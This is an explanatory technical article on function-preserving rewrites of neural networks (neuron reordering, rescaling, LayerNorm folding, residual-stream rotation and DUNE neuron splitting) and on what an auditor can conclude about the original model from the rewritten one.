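# Function-preserving rewrites of neural networks and what auditing the rewritten model shows

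## Neural networks, rewrites and degrees of sameness

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and record every intermediate number it computes. Understanding how the network works is much harder, because a single weight means nothing on its own (*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, 2026) and the computation is spread over millions of weights.

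This is a problem for auditors, who have to establish what a network will and will not do when people rely on it. They can test the network on examples. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that such tests can only confirm that a capability is present, not that one is absent.

An auditor can rewrite a trained network as another network, or as an ordinary program, that computes the same thing or nearly the same thing and is easier to follow. The trained network is the original model, and the version made for reading is the rewritten model. The deployed system, meaning the exact weights, number format and software that serve users, may differ slightly from both. An exact rewrite leaves the output unchanged for every input, apart from rounding error, while an approximate rewrite may change the output on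 some inputs. How much an auditor can learn about the original model from the rewritten one depends first on how close the two are.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A very small network with two inputs, two neurons, one output and no biases looks like this:

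h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + 2·h2

For the input (3, 1), h1 is 4, h2 is 2 and the output y is 8. For (1, 3), h1 is again 4, but x1 − x2 is negative, so h2 is 0 and y is 4.

Doubling the two weights coming into h1 and halving the weight going out of it changes the neuron's value but not the network's function. For the input (3, 1), the neuron's value rises from 4 to 8, but the halved outgoing weight brings its contribution back to 4, so y stays 8. The same holds for every input, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z) for any number z, so ½·ReLU(2x1 + 2x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2).

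The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and adds in a mixture of what they hold. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and has the form W2·σ(W1·h + b1) + b2, where W1 and W2 are tables of weights, b1 and b2 are biases and σ is an activation function. The small network above is an MLP of this form, with ReLU for σ and biases of zero. Apart from a normalisation step, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the input's initial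 vector and everything the layers have added so far.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit in an image network that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A common explanation is that networks encode more concepts than they have neurons, though Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

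Researchers disagree about how much polysemantic neurons hinder an auditor. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalization across related patterns. If that is right, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated patterns have a common theme that nobody has identified yet, and an auditor should probably examine the original neurons before rewriting the network.

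### Three degrees of sameness

Write f for the original model and g for the rewritten one. The strongest relation between them is equality:

f(x) = g(x) for every input x.

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) call this strict equivalence in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*. The rescaled network above meets this standard. The line of algebra about ReLU proves the equality, whereas the check at (3, 1) covers only one input, and many networks that differ elsewhere would also pass it.

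A weaker relation is bounded difference:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every input x in a stated set X.

Here ε is the largest difference allowed, and the double bars denote a measure of the difference's size, such as the largest gap in any single output. Suppose an auditor changes the weight on h2 from 2 to 1.9. The outputs now differ by 0.1·h2. If both inputs lie between 0 and 4, then h2 never exceeds 4 and the outputs never differ by more than 0.4. Without a limit on the inputs, the difference has no bound, and at (1000, 0) it is already 100. A value of ε therefore means little without a stated X. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define the relation over such a set and list its applications, which include pruned networks, retrained networks and quantized networks (which store their weights with fewer bits).

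The weakest of the three is sampled agreement. The auditor draws N inputs from some source, runs both models on them and counts:

(number of sampled inputs on which f and g agree) / N ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the share of disagreements the auditor will tolerate. Delete h2 from the small network altogether, so that y = ReLU(x1 + x2). On any sample in which x2 is at least as large as x1, the shortened network agrees with the original every single time. At (3, 1) it returns 4, and the right answer is 8. Real test sets can mislead in the same way. High similarity on a given set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn, and inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify the differences.

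All three relations depend on what counts as the output. If one classifier gives three classes the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and another gives them (0.25, 0.6, 0.15), both choose the second class. Teuber and colleagues call two networks Top-1 equivalent when they choose the same class for every input in X. This is enough for an auditor who cares only about the label, but it does not support claims about the scores. For example, the claim that no class ever scores above 0.55 holds for the first set of scores and fails for the second.

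When an auditor applies several rewrites in a row, the result is still exact if every rewrite is exact, but the bounds on approximate rewrites add up. Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that approximate equivalences need not be transitive. If g is within 0.4 of f, and a further rewrite is within 0.4 of g, the last model is only sure to be within 0.8 of f, and only on inputs that both bounds cover.

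An auditor would prefer exact equality, but requiring it can limit how much a network can be shrunk. In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar (2021) merges two neurons in a layer when they have the same bias, the same activation function and the same total incoming weight from each group of merged neurons in the layer before. If two earlier neurons have merged, for example, a neuron that receives weights 1 and 3 from them can merge with one that receives 2 and 2, since both totals are 4. The smaller network has exactly the same input-output function. Many networks contain few such neurons, however, so exact merging may shrink them very little. Prabhakar therefore also lets the biases and totals differ by a small amount, which allows many more mergers, and proves a bound on how much the output can change.

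### From equal functions to equal properties

Much of what an auditor wants to establish is a property of inputs and outputs. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on checking compressed networks, gives the usual form:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

P defines a region of inputs and Q is a condition on the output. One such property of the small network is "if both inputs lie between 0 and 4, the output is at most 12".

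If the original model f and the rewritten model g give equal outputs on every input, every property of the form "if P(x) holds, then Q(g(x)) holds" carries over from g to f. If the auditor has proved the property for g, then Q(g(x)) holds for any input x where P(x) holds, and since f(x) = g(x), Q(f(x)) holds too. Likewise, any input on which g breaks a rule makes f break it as well. This argument doesn't depend on how either model works inside. The only caveat is rounding, which can matter when an output is exactly on a threshold.

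Under bounded difference, a property of the rewritten model is guaranteed to hold for the original only if it holds by a margin at least as large as the error bound. With the weight of 1.9, the small network's largest output on inputs between 0 and 4 is 11.6, at (4, 0). Adding the error bound of 0.4, the auditor can conclude that the original never exceeds 12 on those inputs. The original does reach 12 at (4, 0), so the full allowance was needed. An auditor who left it out might report that the output always stays below 11.8, which is true of the rewritten model but false of the original.

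For classifiers the slack has to be twice as large. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a competitor. If it stays positive across a region of slightly altered inputs, no alteration in that region can make the competitor win. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a positive lower bound on the margin as its proof of robustness. If each score can differ by up to ε between the two models, the correct class can lose ε while the competitor gains ε, so the margin can shrink by 2ε. If the rewritten model's margin exceeds 2ε throughout the region, the original's margin is therefore positive there too. If the rewritten model's margin falls below −2ε at some input, the original also misclassifies that input. A lowest margin between −2ε and 2ε is inconclusive for the original, as is any result about inputs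 outside X.

Agreement on sampled inputs supports only statistical claims about the source of those inputs. If the two models give the same answer on 99% of inputs from some source, and the rewritten model gives an unacceptable answer on 2% of them, then the original gives an unacceptable answer on between 1% and 3%. Statistical tests can determine how much to widen that range to allow for the finite sample. These rates don't show for certain how the original behaves on any particular input. The auditor can check a suspicious input by running the original on it, but a single run can't confirm that something never happens.

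### Why equal outputs do not make a network readable

The rescaled network is no easier to understand than the original, and some exact rewrites are much harder to understand. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports an experiment on AlexNet, an image classifier. The researchers counted how many distinct visual concepts lined up with single units in a layer of 256, then applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. Undoing the rotation at the next layer's input preserves the network's function. The number of concepts that lined up with a unit fell by 80% after the rotation.

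The activation function, ReLU, acts on each unit separately, which seems to give the individual units a significance that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found a similar loss of readability in ResNet-50, another image classifier, but not in a modified version without the activation function.

People also use exact rewrites to make models harder for outsiders to compare or reverse-engineer. *Origin Tracer* (2025) describes owners who do this by reordering the weights inside attention and MLP layers, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. An exact rewrite can also be hard to read because of its size. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small transformers into programs in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. The faithful translation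 grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method then prunes and simplifies it.

Matching outputs also don't establish how the original network computes them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built 600 transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some sort the numbers and others count duplicates, and all reach at least 96% accuracy. Claims about internal mechanisms therefore need more than matching outputs, starting with a correspondence map, which is a stated rule that links each part of the rewritten model to a part of the original. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this approach with distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an old one's outputs without linking their parts.

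An auditor choosing a rewrite therefore weighs readability against closeness to the original. Bağcı and colleagues point out that transcoders, wide networks that imitate a layer using few active units at a time, introduce errors because their decomposition is learned. They add that their own method splits neurons without introducing errors. The main options compare as follows.

| Rewrite | Closest sameness usually within reach | Condition |
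|---|---|---|
| Reordering, rescaling or rotating units | Equality | Neighbouring weights compensate for the change |
| Splitting polysemantic neurons | Equality | The parts add up to the original neuron |
| Translation into a program or decision diagram | Equality | Later simplification may reduce it to an approximation |
| Pruning or fine-tuning | Bounded difference | Someone proves a bound; otherwise sampled agreement |
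| Distillation into a smaller model | Bounded difference | Both networks are small enough for a proof; otherwise sampled agreement |
| Transcoders and the replacement models built from them | Sampled agreement | The test inputs resemble the inputs of interest |

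## Reordering, rescaling and rotating a network's internal units

The simplest exact rewrites keep a network's architecture and change only its weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines them by the equation

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every input x,

where θ is the full set of weights and g is a rule that turns one set of weights into another. The rule doubles as a correspondence map, since it fixes where each old unit has gone. How much freedom the auditor has depends on what the network does to a unit's value next. An activation function leaves very little, while the residual stream of a transformer allows a great deal.

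### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take again the small network with the neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and the output h1 + 2·h2. An auditor who lists h2 first has to move its outgoing weight along with it, and the network then returns 2·h2 + h1, which is the same number. For an MLP of any size, a permutation matrix P (a table with a single 1 in each row and column, and zeros elsewhere) does the reordering:

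W1′ = P·W1, b1′ = P·b1, W2′ = W2·Pᵀ

The activation function is the same for every neuron, so σ(P·z) = P·σ(z), and Pᵀ then restores the values to their original order before the next layer uses them. This works for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time.

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, which is 2 for the small network and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, a normal width in a small language model, the number of orders has almost 6,000 digits. A neuron's position therefore carries no information, and a finding about "neuron 417" is useless to anyone whose copy of the model lists the neurons differently.

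Rescaling needs a particular kind of activation function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the rule for one neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a is

(w, b, a) → (c·w, c·b, a/c) for any c > 0.

Multiplying a unit's input z by c and dividing its output by c preserves the network's function if the activation function σ satisfies σ(c·z) = c·σ(z). ReLU satisfies this for positive c but not for negative c. For example, if z is 1 and c is −2, ReLU(c·z) is 0, while c·ReLU(z) is −2. GELU, the smoother relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, doesn't satisfy it even for positive c, since GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, which is more than double.

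The size of a ReLU neuron's value is therefore not meaningful on its own. An auditor could rescale any neuron that ever fires to make it look like the strongest in its layer. It is safer to report the neuron's value multiplied by its outgoing weight, because the scaling factor c cancels. Rescaled copies of a network give the same outputs, but they may respond differently to further training.

Auditors are unlikely to find a general rule for rewriting ReLU networks beyond reordering and positive rescaling. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that these two operations and their combinations are the only quasianalytic maps of the whole parameter space that preserve the network's function. Quasianalytic maps are roughly those whose behaviour near one point determines them everywhere. The result applies to fully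 connected, convolutional and residual networks. It concerns rules that work for every setting of the weights, so a particular network can still have other equivalents. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. Rewrites that add or merge neurons also fall outside the theorem, because they change the architecture.

Transformers, which the theorem doesn't cover, have further freedom in their attention steps. Each attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and compares the results to set how much weight one position gives another. A value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O then determine what the head copies across. The comparison depends only on the product W_Qᵀ·W_K and the copying only on W_O·W_V, so an auditor can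 insert any invertible matrix and its inverse into the middle of either product without changing the output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore treat the two products as the standard description of a head. An auditor who interprets the entries of W_Q alone is reading one arbitrary choice among infinitely many. Many newer models use rotary position encodings, which narrow the choice for queries and keys by acting on both vectors before the comparison.

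### Folding LayerNorm into neighbouring weights

Most current language models normalize a copy of the residual stream before each attention step or MLP reads it. LayerNorm, the version GPT-2 uses, takes a vector h with D entries, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale α, and adds a learned bias β. An auditor can move all of these operations except the division into the weights on either side.

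The scale and bias go into the matrix that reads the result. Write u for the vector after the division, and W and b for the weights and bias of the next layer. Then

W·(diag(α)·u + β) + b = (W·diag(α))·u + (W·β + b),

so a new matrix W·diag(α) and a new bias W·β + b do the whole job.

The auditor moves the mean subtraction in the other direction, into the matrices that write to the stream. Suppose the stream holds (5, 1, 3) and a layer adds (1, 1, 4). The sum is (6, 2, 7), with mean 5, so LayerNorm's first operation gives (1, −3, 2). The auditor can instead centre each vector, subtracting its mean, before the addition. Then (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0), (1, 1, 4) becomes (−1, −1, 2), and their sum is again (1, −3, 2). Centring multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, so the auditor multiplies the initial token vectors, every output matrix and every output bias by that matrix once. The stream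 then always has mean zero.

The auditor can't fold the division into the weights, because the divisor depends on the vector. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and (6, 8) has length 10, so both become (0.6, 0.8), whereas a fixed matrix would return twice as much for the second vector as for the first. Folding therefore leaves RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, up to a constant that the weights can also absorb. Llama models already use RMSNorm, so the auditor only has to fold the learned scale. Removing the division as well requires fine-tuning, which changes the function.

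Folding is worth doing even for an auditor who plans no other rewrite, because it lets the weights be compared directly. Without it, the apparent weights between a direction in the stream and a neuron are off by the factor α, which differs from coordinate to coordinate.

### Rotating the residual stream

With the normalization reduced to a division by length, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking language models, prove this as a theorem. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that Rᵀ·R = I. In a transformer with RMSNorm, make the following replacements throughout:

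- each token's initial vector e becomes R·e
- each matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_in·Rᵀ
- each matrix W_out that writes to the stream becomes R·W_out, and its bias b_out becomes R·b_out
- the final matrix W_head, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, becomes W_head·Rᵀ

All other biases stay as they are. The new network computes the same function as the old one.

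At the bottom of the network, the new stream holds R·h where the old one held h. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so normalizing R·h gives R·u, where u is the normalized h. The reading matrix cancels the rotation, since W_in·Rᵀ·R·u = W_in·u, so every neuron and attention head receives the same inputs as before. Each layer then writes R·z, where z is what it wrote before. Since R·h + R·z = R·(h + z), the new stream is still the old one rotated. At the top, W_head·Rᵀ cancels the rotation, so the network's output is unchanged.

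Everything here rests on rotation and normalization giving the same result in either order. Take x = (3, 4) and let R turn vectors by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a):

- normalize, then rotate: (3, 4) → (0.6, 0.8) → (−0.8, 0.6)
- rotate, then normalize: (3, 4) → (−4, 3) → (−0.8, 0.6)

The results agree. With ReLU they don't:

- apply ReLU, then rotate: (3, 4) → (3, 4) → (−4, 3)
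- rotate, then apply ReLU: (3, 4) → (−4, 3) → (0, 3)

ReLU sets each negative coordinate to zero, and a rotation changes which coordinates are negative. For example, rotating (3, 4) counterclockwise by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3). Rotating that back gives (3, 0), so the 4 is lost.

The same vector shows why the learned scale has to be removed before rotating. If α is (2, 1), then normalizing, scaling and rotating (3, 4) gives (−0.8, 1.2), while rotating first and then normalizing and scaling gives (−1.6, 0.6). *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the separate scales with a single number for all coordinates, which commutes with rotation but, unlike folding, alters the model. After fine-tuning, it reports a 0.4% rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

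An auditor can therefore choose any axes for the residual stream, as long as every layer uses the same ones, but the axes of an MLP's neurons are fixed. Each part of a transformer allows the following exact changes.

| Part of the transformer | Exact changes available | What rules out more |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons with GELU | Reordering | The activation function acts on each neuron separately |
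| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | The activation function acts on each neuron separately |
| Inside an attention head | Any invertible change that cancels in the query–key or value–output product | Rotary position encodings, for queries and keys |
| Residual stream after folding | Any rotation or reflection | Division by length, which uneven stretching would disturb |
| Input tokens and output scores | None | Each one stands for a particular word or piece of a word |

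In Llama 2 models, a few coordinates of the stream hold much larger values than the rest, which makes the values hard to store in 4 bits. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream with a matrix that spreads each coordinate evenly over all the others. This removes the outliers without changing the output, so an auditor who reports an unusually large coordinate is describing a choice of axes. The output stays the same only until the values are rounded to 4 bits. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does, so the quantized versions of the original and rotated models are different functions.

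Rounding error can also make a rewritten model behave differently from the original, even when the two are provably equal in exact arithmetic. When Ashkboos and colleagues computed their rotations for SliceGPT in single precision (32 bits per number), the model's final accuracy shifted, and they switched to double precision. An auditor therefore still needs to run both models on the same inputs.

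### Choosing among the equivalent forms

Every rotation gives an equally correct model, so the auditor needs some other criterion for choosing one. Researchers have tried at least three: short connections, large variance and smooth signals.

In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) reorder neurons to make a network easier to draw. They give each neuron a position on a page and score each connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. If a layer's left neuron connects mostly to the right input and its right neuron mostly to the left input, swapping the two neurons uncrosses the lines and lowers the total score. Trying every order would take far too long, so they pick the neurons with the largest total weights, find the best swap for each, and make it if it lowers the total score.

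The swaps leave the function unchanged, but Liu and colleagues make them during training and add a penalty on long connections that pushes most weights towards zero. The resulting networks are often readable at a glance. A network trained to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59 split into three separate modules. Disabling any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the network seems to choose its answer by combining the modules' outputs, as in a vote. On handwritten digits, the method lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 98.0%, and on one of three formula-fitting tasks the error rose about tenfold. An auditor with a finished model can use only the swaps. These can tidy a diagram, but a network trained without the penalty will still have nearly all of its connections, so there is little reason to expect the result to be readable.

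Rotations allow more choice. To choose one for SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues run sample text through the model, record the residual stream, and compute its principal components. The first component is the direction along which the recorded vectors' squared components have the largest sum, the second is the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to the first, and so on. With these directions as axes, the early coordinates carry most of the signal and the late ones very little.

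The principal components change from layer to layer, so SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each attention step and MLP. This stays exact only if an extra matrix converts the stream from one set of axes to the next. That matrix goes on the residual connection, which previously carried the stream forward unchanged, and the neighbouring weights can't absorb it. In the original model, coordinate 7 after a layer equals coordinate 7 before it plus whatever the layer added. With a new basis at every layer, following a quantity through the model means multiplying by a matrix each time. An auditor tracing information through the model is therefore better off with one rotation for the whole stream, even if it suits no single layer perfectly.

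SliceGPT goes on to delete the trailing coordinates, which makes the rewrite approximate. Deleting 10% of them raises the perplexity of the largest Llama 2 model from 3.32 to 3.69. But the directions with the most energy are not always the most important, because later layers may barely use a direction that carries large values and may multiply the tiny values in another by a hundred. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, estimate how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each direction and combine this with the energy. When they removed 30% of the directions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 57 with principal components and to 30 with their own basis. Each basis gives an exact rewrite until the deletion starts, so the gap reflects how the directions were ranked, and it is good evidence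 against judging importance by energy alone. Neither ranking was designed to find directions that a person can understand.

Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, aim to make networks understandable to humans. They insert the product P⁻¹·P after a layer's weight matrix W, which leaves the network's output unchanged, and read the signal P·W·x instead of W·x. They choose the rotation P that makes these signals as smooth as possible over the whole training set, measuring smoothness by how small the second derivative is along the list of values. P has to be restricted to rotations because otherwise P = 0 would give a perfectly flat signal. P⁻¹ is applied before the activation function, so the function still acts on the neurons' original values, as the ReLU example requires.

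Amey and colleagues tested descrambling on DEERNet, a small network that estimates distances within molecules from measurements of electron spins. Its raw first weight matrix looks like noise. After descrambling, they could see that the first layer removes high-frequency noise and the constant background, and converts a cubic frequency scale to a linear one. The second layer maps fast oscillations to short distances and slow ones to long distances. They understood the network well enough to build a replica by hand.

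An auditor who searches for smooth signals may find them whether or not they mean anything. The cubic scale suggests that this did not happen here, because frequency in the experiment depends on the inverse cube of distance, and the smoothness criterion could not have produced that relationship. But the criterion worked because the network processes signals that vary over time, which are naturally expected to be smooth. Nobody would expect neighbouring coordinates of a language model's stream to vary smoothly, and Amey and colleagues accept that finding the right criterion for another field may take a lot of creativity.

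### Reusing feature labels on another training run

Developers often train the same architecture more than once, starting from different random weights. An auditor who has labelled the features of one model would like to reuse the labels on the next. If the second model were an exact rewrite of the first, the auditor would only need to find the right reordering and rotation.

Earlier work on matching separately trained networks concentrated on reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders the neurons of one network to match another's as closely as possible, then averages the two sets of weights. Without reordering, the averaged network normally performs badly. After reordering, two separately trained ResNet image classifiers could be averaged in any proportion without a rise in error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The paper also gives a counterexample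 showing that reordering is not always enough to make averaging work.

For transformers, reordering alone isn't enough to make two models blend well. Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models and measured how far the loss (prediction error on test text) of a blend rises above the two models' average loss. The rise was 4.35 with no matching, 1.58 with only reordering, and 0.41 when they also allowed a rotation of the residual stream. The rotations they found by comparing weights looked largely arbitrary.

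McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tests whether feature labels still apply after the move. The study uses a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which checks whether strings of brackets are properly nested, and Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. The research group EleutherAI has published nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one copy. A sparse autoencoder is a network whose encoder turns the stream into a long list of features, with few active at a time, and whose decoder rebuilds the stream from them. Auditors label the features in that list.

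The autoencoder failed when McCann applied it unchanged to another copy of Pythia. In the upper layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average vector. McCann then ran the same text through both copies and found the rotation that best mapped one stream onto the other. With this rotation applied, the autoencoder recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked random. By the distance measure McCann uses, a random rotation in 512 dimensions is about 32.00 from no rotation, and the fitted ones averaged 31.99.

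*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found much the same in two 125-million-parameter language models that differed only in their random start. After the models were aligned by the directions they use for output tokens, the axes on which they represented intermediate concepts were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with about 91 degrees for unrelated axes.

The study's own results suggest that McCann is too optimistic in concluding that porting an interpretation from one model to another takes a single matrix multiplication. In the bracket-checking model, the autoencoder also recovered 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the stream. It can therefore reconstruct a signal well even if its features don't match anything in particular, and a rotation that only aligns the directions of large variance may be enough for a good score.

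For labels, the more relevant test is whether a feature fires on the same words in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. About half of the features had a correlation above 0.5 at the best layer, and 15% did at the worst. If those figures are typical, an auditor who rotated the dictionary and kept all the labels would mislabel a large part of the second model.

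Researchers often use a shortcut that performs even worse. They train one autoencoder per model and count the features whose decoder directions are similar. By that count, at least 99% of features in the middle layers of the Pythia copies matched, even though a random rotation should have scrambled the decoder directions. The similarity probably comes from something other than shared features, perhaps from autoencoders that began training with the same random numbers.

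Separate training runs also don't produce exact rewrites of each other. McCann searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that would align the weights of the bracket-checking models, but large differences remained. The measured effects of disabling each component in one model correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, although most pairs of models gave nearly identical outputs. An auditor should treat a second training run as a new model and the old labels as suggestions. A reasonable procedure is to fit the rotation on shared text, run the old dictionary on the rotated stream, keep the labels of features that fire in the same places, and examine the other features from scratch.

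The same applies to checkpoints from a single training run. An autoencoder trained on an early checkpoint of one Pythia copy failed on the final checkpoint, but after a fitted rotation it explained 73% of the variance. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and all the models in these studies are tiny by current standards. McCann leaves open whether the pattern holds above 10 billion parameters.

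Oskin suggests avoiding the problem by fixing the axes in advance. In one experiment, Oskin drew a random basis before training and added a penalty that made the model's coordinates uncorrelated in that basis. Seven of eight runs trained successfully, with perplexity rising from 19.1 to 19.5. Models trained this way would be easier to compare. But the penalty doesn't determine which concept goes on which axis, so two models could still use the same axes for different concepts.

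### Disguised models and unchanged neurons

Function-preserving rewrites can also make a model's internals harder to read, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues use them this way for privacy. In their system, ConjFormer, a user applies a secret rotation to the vectors for a text before sending them to a server, which runs a copy of the model rotated to match. An attacker who compares the vectors with a public table of token vectors normally has the right token among the ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. With the rotation in place, the attacks the researchers tried succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. Inside the MLPs they could only reorder the neurons, for the reason given in the ReLU example.

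A developer could rotate a model in the same way before handing it to an auditor, and any published dictionary of that model's features would stop working. Yukhimchuk and colleagues list what is still exposed to the server after the rotation, including the lengths of vectors, the distances between them and the attention scores. An auditor with the complete model also has the token vectors, which the server never receives. If the auditor has an unrotated reference copy too, they can match each token's vector across the two models and solve for the rotation. Without a reference copy, they can still train a new dictionary on the rotated model, because that method doesn't depend on the axes, but they would have to label its features from scratch.

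These rewrites don't change what the MLP neurons respond to. Reordering moves a neuron, and rescaling multiplies its value by a constant. Rotating the residual stream applies the same rotation to the neuron's incoming weights, so the neuron receives the same sum for every input. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans still responds to all three in any of the n! orders, and separating them requires a rewrite that adds neurons to the layer.

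## Splitting neurons that respond to several concepts

Early work on adding neurons to a trained network without changing its function aimed to save training time. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, copied a neuron together with its incoming weights, then divided its outgoing weights by the number of copies. In the small network with output y = h1 + 2·h2, a second copy of h2 gives

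y = h1 + 1·h2 + 1·h2′.

The two copies always have the same value, so the output stays the same. An image classifier that started from a smaller trained network this way reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training batches, about 2 million fewer than a classifier of the same size that started from random weights. Chen and colleagues also made networks deeper by inserting layers that at first return their input unchanged. This works with ReLU, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, but it doesn't work with a sigmoid.

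Identical copies of a neuron can stay identical during training, so Chen and colleagues usually add a little noise to them, which makes the rewrite approximate. Without noise the rewrite is exact, but it doesn't help an auditor, because every copy of a polysemantic neuron responds to the same mixture of concepts. To separate the concepts, an auditor has to divide the neuron's incoming weights so that each part responds to different inputs.

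### How DUNE divides a neuron

DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, divides a neuron's incoming weights. It assumes that when a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, different units in the previous layer drive its response to each. For example, suppose a neuron with weights (4, 3, 2) and bias 1 takes input from three units that detect fur, strings and anything brown, in that order.

1. **Collect the top activations.** The auditor runs many images through the network and keeps the image patches on which the neuron's value is highest. Here they include dogs, with inputs (1, 0, 1), and violins, with inputs (0, 1, 1).
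2. **Compute the contribution vectors.** Multiplying each input by its weight gives (4, 0, 2) for a dog and (0, 3, 2) for a violin. The auditor scales each vector to length 1, so that only the mix of inputs matters. The results are about (0.89, 0, 0.45) and (0, 0.83, 0.55).
3. **Cluster them.** An algorithm called HDBSCAN groups vectors that lie close together. It works out the number of clusters from the data and leaves ambiguous vectors out. The average of each cluster stands for one concept.
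4. **Divide the weights.** Each cluster gets its own subunit. If one cluster's average is clearly the largest for some input, its subunit takes the whole weight on that input. Otherwise all the subunits share the weight equally. The dog subunit takes the 4 and the violin subunit takes the 3. On the third input, 0.45 and 0.55 are too close to call, so each subunit gets 1.
5. **Sum the subunits.** Their total replaces the original neuron's value.

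The subunits therefore have weights (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). DUNE divides the bias according to each subunit's average share of the weights. Each has all of one weight, none of another and half of the third, so each gets a bias of 0.5.

An average counts as clearly the largest if it still exceeds the others after being multiplied by a margin ρ between 0 and 1. If the averages of several top clusters are too close to pass this test, their subunits share the weight. With ρ = 0.5 the third weight is shared, as above, while any ρ over about 0.81 would give it all to the violin subunit. DUNE tries twenty values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own clusters.

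The sum is exact because, for any input x,

(w₁·x + b₁) + (w₂·x + b₂) = (w₁ + w₂)·x + (b₁ + b₂) = w·x + b.

For the dog input (1, 0, 1), the subunits give 5.5 and 1.5. Their sum is 7, the same as the original neuron's 4 + 2 + 1.

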